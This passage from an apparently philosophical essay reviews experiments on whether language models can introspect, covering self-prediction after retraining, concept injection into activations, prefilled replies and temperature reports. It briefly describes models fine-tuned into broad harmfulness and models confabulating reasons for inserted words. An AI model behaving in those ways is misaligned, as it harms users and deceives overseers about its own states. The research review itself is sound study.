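An explanation can also work without making sense to a human reader. The researchers trained the model to answer in a single sentence when given a certain word, then asked it for synonyms of that word. One of its suggestions was "lack". Asking the same model for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. By the researchers' test, "lack" is a fairly good report, even though a person reading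 it wouldn't know to expect shorter answers.

None of these words had an established meaning for the model, so the experiment could not show whether an old explanation persists when the model's use of a familiar word changes. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues came closer to testing this. They changed models' existing behaviour and found that the models predicted their new behaviour. To test for the lag in the chicory case, researchers would have to start with a word that a model could already explain correctly, change how the model uses it, and ask for the explanation again.

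## What models can report about their own states: the experiments

Binder and colleagues tested whether language models can still predict properties of their own answers after further training has changed those answers. Suppose a model would continue a certain list of countries with "Somalia". If asked what the second character of its answer would be, it should say "o". Its developers then train it further, and it now continues the list with "China". It should now say "h", even though nobody has told it that its answer has changed.

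### Predicting one's own behaviour

Before training, most models predicted their own behaviour no better than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on about 30,000 correct answers to questions about itself, then tested it on kinds of task it had not met in training. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

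So many examples might simply teach a model how it usually behaves, which another model could learn from them too. To check, the researchers trained a different model on the same examples. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour hardly helped.

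Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own answer by internally running the calculation it would use to produce it, and then picks out the second character. An outsider can't run that calculation. Such a prediction would resemble Burge's self-verifying judgements, which contain the thoughts they report, except that it could be wrong. This mechanism would also explain why the models failed with longer answers. They could not predict whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, perhaps because there was too much to simulate.

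The comparison with an outsider tests for privileged access, as Gertler's comparison of Nick with Nora does. A thinker might know her own states without that access. These models do badly by the standard of process reliability, because a method that is right less than half the time is too unreliable for knowledge.

To change the behaviour of a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, the researchers trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, none of them about the model itself. GPT-4o's behaviour then changed on other prompts too. Where it had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

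This tests the tracking condition. Once the model's answer has changed to "China", the second character is no longer "o", and a model that tracks its behaviour stops predicting "o". GPT-4o did so only to some extent. At least 43% of its predictions matched neither the old behaviour nor the new, so it often stopped making the old prediction without making the right one.

Further training might have made the model's answers more uniform and so easier to guess. To control for this, the researchers selected test questions on which always guessing the most common answer would have worked equally well before and after the training. The model's predictions still matched its new behaviour better than its old. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 much weaker ones. A more serious limit is that models began to lose the ability to predict themselves when the researchers used more than 1,000 samples.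 Larkin's account of introspection allows for this kind of breakdown, since it holds that an inner mechanism reports our thoughts and could fail.

Later evidence is mixed on whether models predict their own behavior better than outsiders do. Binder and colleagues had already found no advantage when a model predicted whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama scored 74.5% at predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% at predicting Llama. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about themselves and about each other, and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behavior than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

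*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) points out that training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. Researchers who score the predictions against the behaviour in the training examples will therefore overestimate what the model knows about itself. They have to measure its behaviour again after training, as Binder and colleagues did.

### A model and its near double

Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, which might explain why Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o predicts it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) set out to control for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by asking whether a model's reports match its own states better than they match the states of a nearly identical model.

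They tested 21 open models, meaning models whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, and gave them no special training. In one experiment, each model dealt with pairs of sentences that differed slightly, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so the researchers could read off which sentence it favoured and by how much. They also asked it questions such as which was the better English sentence. For model A and sentences S₁ and S₂, the two scores are:

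D_A = log P_A(S₁) − log P_A(S₂)

M_A = log P_A(answering "S₁") − log P_A(answering "S₂")

D_A measures the preference in model A's probabilities, and M_A measures it in A's answers. If A's answers report its own probabilities, then over many pairs M_A should correlate better with D_A than with D_B, the same score for another model, B. This comparison was demanding for some of the models because they differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

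Song and colleagues analysed 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed at least a little. The correlations between the models' answers and probabilities were weak, never above 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a differently seeded copy or of other models in the same family. The match with unrelated models was only about 0.03 worse. After accounting for how similar the models' probabilities were, the researchers found no additional correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

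A second experiment, in which models had to say which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result. Two of its four sets of 1,000 items consisted of nonsense sentences or random strings of words. These had no correct continuation, so two models could not agree on them just because both were right.

This is something like a discrimination condition, because a model passes only if its reports fit its own state better than they fit a look-alike's. But the models' failure is worse than Sally's. Sally can't tell a water thought from a twater thought, but her belief about her thought still changes when the thought does. If a model answers questions about grammar from general knowledge of English, its answers might stay the same even if its own probabilities changed, so it would fail the tracking condition too.

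The comparison has little power when two models are very close. Suppose that A's answers depend only on A's probabilities and unrelated noise. Then, writing *r* for correlation:

*r*(M_A, D_B) = *r*(M_A, D_A) × *r*(D_A, D_B)

If model A's answers correlate with its own probabilities at 0.25, and its probabilities correlate with model B's at 0.98, then A's answers should correlate with B's probabilities at 0.245. That difference of 0.005 would be very hard to detect, even though the answers depend entirely on A. If the two models' probabilities correlated at only 0.6, the correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities would fall to 0.15, a difference of 0.10. Finding only small differences between unrelated models is therefore better evidence against self-access than finding none between nearly identical ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might do better.

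### Does introspection require an advantage?

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This criterion does not require the model to do better than an outsider.

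They apply this to two conversations with versions of Google's Gemini. In one, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process, claiming to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way to do. They conclude that the account imitates what human writers say and does not count as introspection.

The other conversation was about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model has no direct access to its temperature. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, noted how plain this was, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote something wild about stampeding hordes and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the style of the sentence, which led to the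 judgement. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection.

A reader of the sentence could have reached the same conclusion. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a reply in which Song and others found that a different model, given the same prompt and text, estimated the temperature just as accurately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures. Whether this matters depends on what introspection is supposed to provide. Michaelian, who accepted that Nora's beliefs about Nick's thoughts might be as well justified as Nick's own, could accept the same about models.

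The criterion comes close to the tracking condition, since a report that depends causally on the temperature would often have been different if the temperature had been. But the causal chain runs through the text, which threatens safety. Comșa and Shanahan note that anyone can give a model another model's conversation, and it will continue as if the earlier replies were its own. It might then report the other model's temperature as its own. They reduced this risk by having Gemini write the sentence and judge it within a single reply.

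### Injected thoughts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements that rule out cases like the temperature report. A report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through anything the model has written. The model must also register internally that it is in that state, rather than just produce a word. Lindsey did not test this last requirement directly.

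To test the others, Lindsey altered the patterns of activation inside models. Lindsey took the pattern produced by a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average pattern for many other words, leaving a pattern that roughly represents bread. Lindsey then told a model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the bread pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

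A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best Anthropic models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use reported detecting one. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

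The false alarms and the hits test different conditions. For a belief that there has been an injection, the tracking condition requires that there be no false alarms. Nozick also requires that the model would hold the belief if it were true, and the model usually fails this requirement. Suppose that 50 trials out of 100 contain an injection, and that the model answers "no" whenever it does not detect one. It answers "yes" 10 times and is always right, so a "yes" is good evidence of an injection. It answers "no" 90 times and is right 50 times, or 56%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

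The ability also depends heavily on the model's training and on the prompt. Models trained only to predict text did no better than chance. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection.

In another test, Lindsey showed a model a sentence while injecting an unrelated concept, to see whether it would confuse the injected thought with what it was reading. The model could often name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about, and it could still copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. Every model in the study did both more often than chance.

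### Did you mean to say that?

People who use a model through its programming interface can write part of its reply, a technique developers call prefilling. Lindsey used prefilling to test whether models can distinguish their own words from words someone else inserted into their replies.

The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in a random answer, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial but injected the model's internal pattern for "bread" while it was reading the sentence, before the word appeared. With the injection, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it.

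Injecting an unrelated concept had much less effect, and injecting the bread pattern after the word had appeared did not reduce the apologies. So the model's reports depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared, and not only on whether "bread" made sense in the conversation. This means its reports track its earlier states to some extent.

It is less clear whether the model was mistaken when it accepted the word. Lindsey describes the injection as fooling the model, since the model had not chosen to say "bread". But if an intention is just a state that prepares the model to say a certain word, the injection may have given it an intention to say "bread". The model's report would then be correct, although its explanation would still be false.

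### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials without an injection, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama, neither model reported one. How often they detected real injections depended on the layer, or stage of processing, at which the researchers added the pattern. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%.

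Naming the concept was much harder than detecting an injection. Llama named it correctly in 12.9% of trials at its best layer, or about two in five of the trials in which it detected an injection. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Having the model say the concept word before the trial began improved its identification of the concept more than its detection of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

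The discrimination argument concerns knowledge of *what* one is thinking. A model can correctly report that there has been an injection without knowing what was injected. Only the identification rates bear on whether a model knows the content of its state, and they are low even when the alternatives are as different as bread and volcanoes.

The controls also raise a problem about safety. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, the researchers asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and it said yes in 29% of trials. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies. It said yes to the original question more often than to either of these, so there seems to be a real signal. But if its method is to say yes when something seems odd, that method could easily have led it to a false belief.

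Wording also affects the results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) looked for a signal in both the answer a model gave and the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. Llama-70B scored 75.2% without background reading, but 37.9% after reading a document that encouraged it to introspect. The document had the opposite effect on Qwen-32B, another open model.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested discrimination more directly. In Lindsey's design, a model could succeed by noticing anything strange, because only the injection trials were strange. Singh et al. added trials with unaltered activations but a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these trials injections. When "a manipulated prompt" was also a choice, Llama performed near chance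 and mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

The models therefore failed to tell two situations apart even though the difference lay partly inside the model. Singh and colleagues point out that this does not prove that models cannot introspect, since someone might be well aware of a thought without knowing whether a book or a brain surgeon had put it there. They expect that training could teach models to separate the two kinds of trial. But such training might only teach them this one task, so the researchers want evidence about the internal process as well as correct answers.

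### Noticing one's own retraining

Several researchers have tested whether a model's reports about itself reflect changes made by training. In earlier work that Lindsey describes, Plunkett and others trained GPT-4o to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. The model could then describe those preferences fairly accurately without looking at its choices. Because the preferences were random, general knowledge of how people choose would not have helped.

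Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that accurate reports of this kind can emerge when a model is trained only on the decisions. They also estimated which parts of the network contributed to the decisions and which to the reports. These parts overlapped more in models that reported accurately. The overlap suggests that the report draws on the same states as the decision, and Gibbons's account would need this sort of evidence to apply to models.

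A model can sometimes report correctly on itself without drawing on rich information about its internal state. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model could then say what its first word would be, although its training had not included questions about its first word. It may have just learned to associate each question with a word and produced that word whenever the question appeared.

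*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) comes closer to the case of the retrained model whose reports might lag behind the change. Researchers trained models in a way that made them broadly harmful, asked them to assess themselves, then trained them to behave well and asked again. The models described themselves as more harmful after the first round and less so after the second. The effect was strong in models made harmful by training on trivia, but weak and inconsistent in those trained on code.

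These reports seem to track the models' behaviour, but a self-description is also behaviour. A model that has become more likely to write sinister things may write them about itself too, without drawing on any state it is describing. Its reports would then change with retraining for the same reason its stories and advice did.

It is harder for a model to describe how it differs from its earlier version. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained an adapter, a small addition to a model's weights, on many retrained models together with descriptions of what the retraining had changed. With the adapter attached, a new retrained model could describe its own changes.

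In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to unintended effects of retraining. They collected 213 retrained models from a public website and compared each one's responses to 1,523 safety prompts with those of the model it came from. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories. The adapters also worked on models and categories absent from their training data. They generally did better when given the original model's internal outputs and the changes made by retraining as separate inputs.

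This tests something like comparative knowledge, and it succeeds because the adapter has what Sally lacks. The adapter can access both sides of the comparison, and it learned what the differences mean from measurements people made from outside. In this respect it resembles Nora's brain scanner, except that its readings appear as the model's own words.

The most direct experiment would show a model its own internal states and those of a retrained copy, and ask which are its own. Nobody seems to have run it, but researchers have run similar tests with text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to say which of ten models had written a passage, and they scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. According to *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), models noticed changes to their own written reasoning about as well as they noticed changes to another model's.

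### A difference outside the model

The table lists the main tests, what the researchers varied in each, and the condition on which the results bear.

| Test | What varied | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, predictions by another model | Which model made the prediction | Privileged access |
| Binder and colleagues, further training | The model's weights | Tracking |
| Song and colleagues | Whose probabilities they compared with the answers | Discrimination, in a statistical form |
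| Comșa and Shanahan, temperature | The randomness of the output | Tracking, by way of the text |
| Lindsey, injected thoughts | The model's activations | Tracking |
| Lederman and Mahowald, questions about hands and cows | The question | Safety |
| Singh and colleagues, three choices | The activations or the prompt | Discrimination |
| Yoshida and colleagues | The weights, compared with the original model's | Comparative knowledge |

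The experiment in each row varied something in a model, its settings or its text. The discrimination argument concerns a difference that need not show up in any of these. Two models with identical weights and settings, like the English and English\* models, give the same reports in reply to the same text, apart from random variation, even if those reports are about different things because their words have different histories.

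Suppose a laboratory on Twin Earth has a model with the same weights as one on Earth, and both laboratories repeat Lindsey's experiment with the word "water". Each records the pattern that "Tell me about water" produces, injects it and asks the model what it notices. Given the same random choices, the two models succeed on the same trials. The researchers on Earth write that their model correctly identified a thought about water. Those on Twin Earth write the same words, correctly recording that their model identified a thought about twater.

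If someone secretly swapped the two machines, neither laboratory's results would change. Each would still mark "water" as correct, although its machine had learned the word on the other planet and might still be using it for the liquid there. The researchers can check whether the word a model reports matches the label they gave the pattern, but what the label and the report are about depends on where each came from.

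No report that depends only on a model's internal state and the text it receives could reveal the difference, so a better model would have the same limit. This limit does not show that the reports are wrong, because a report that draws on the state it describes may inherit that state's content. The experiments can provide evidence that a report does draw on that state.
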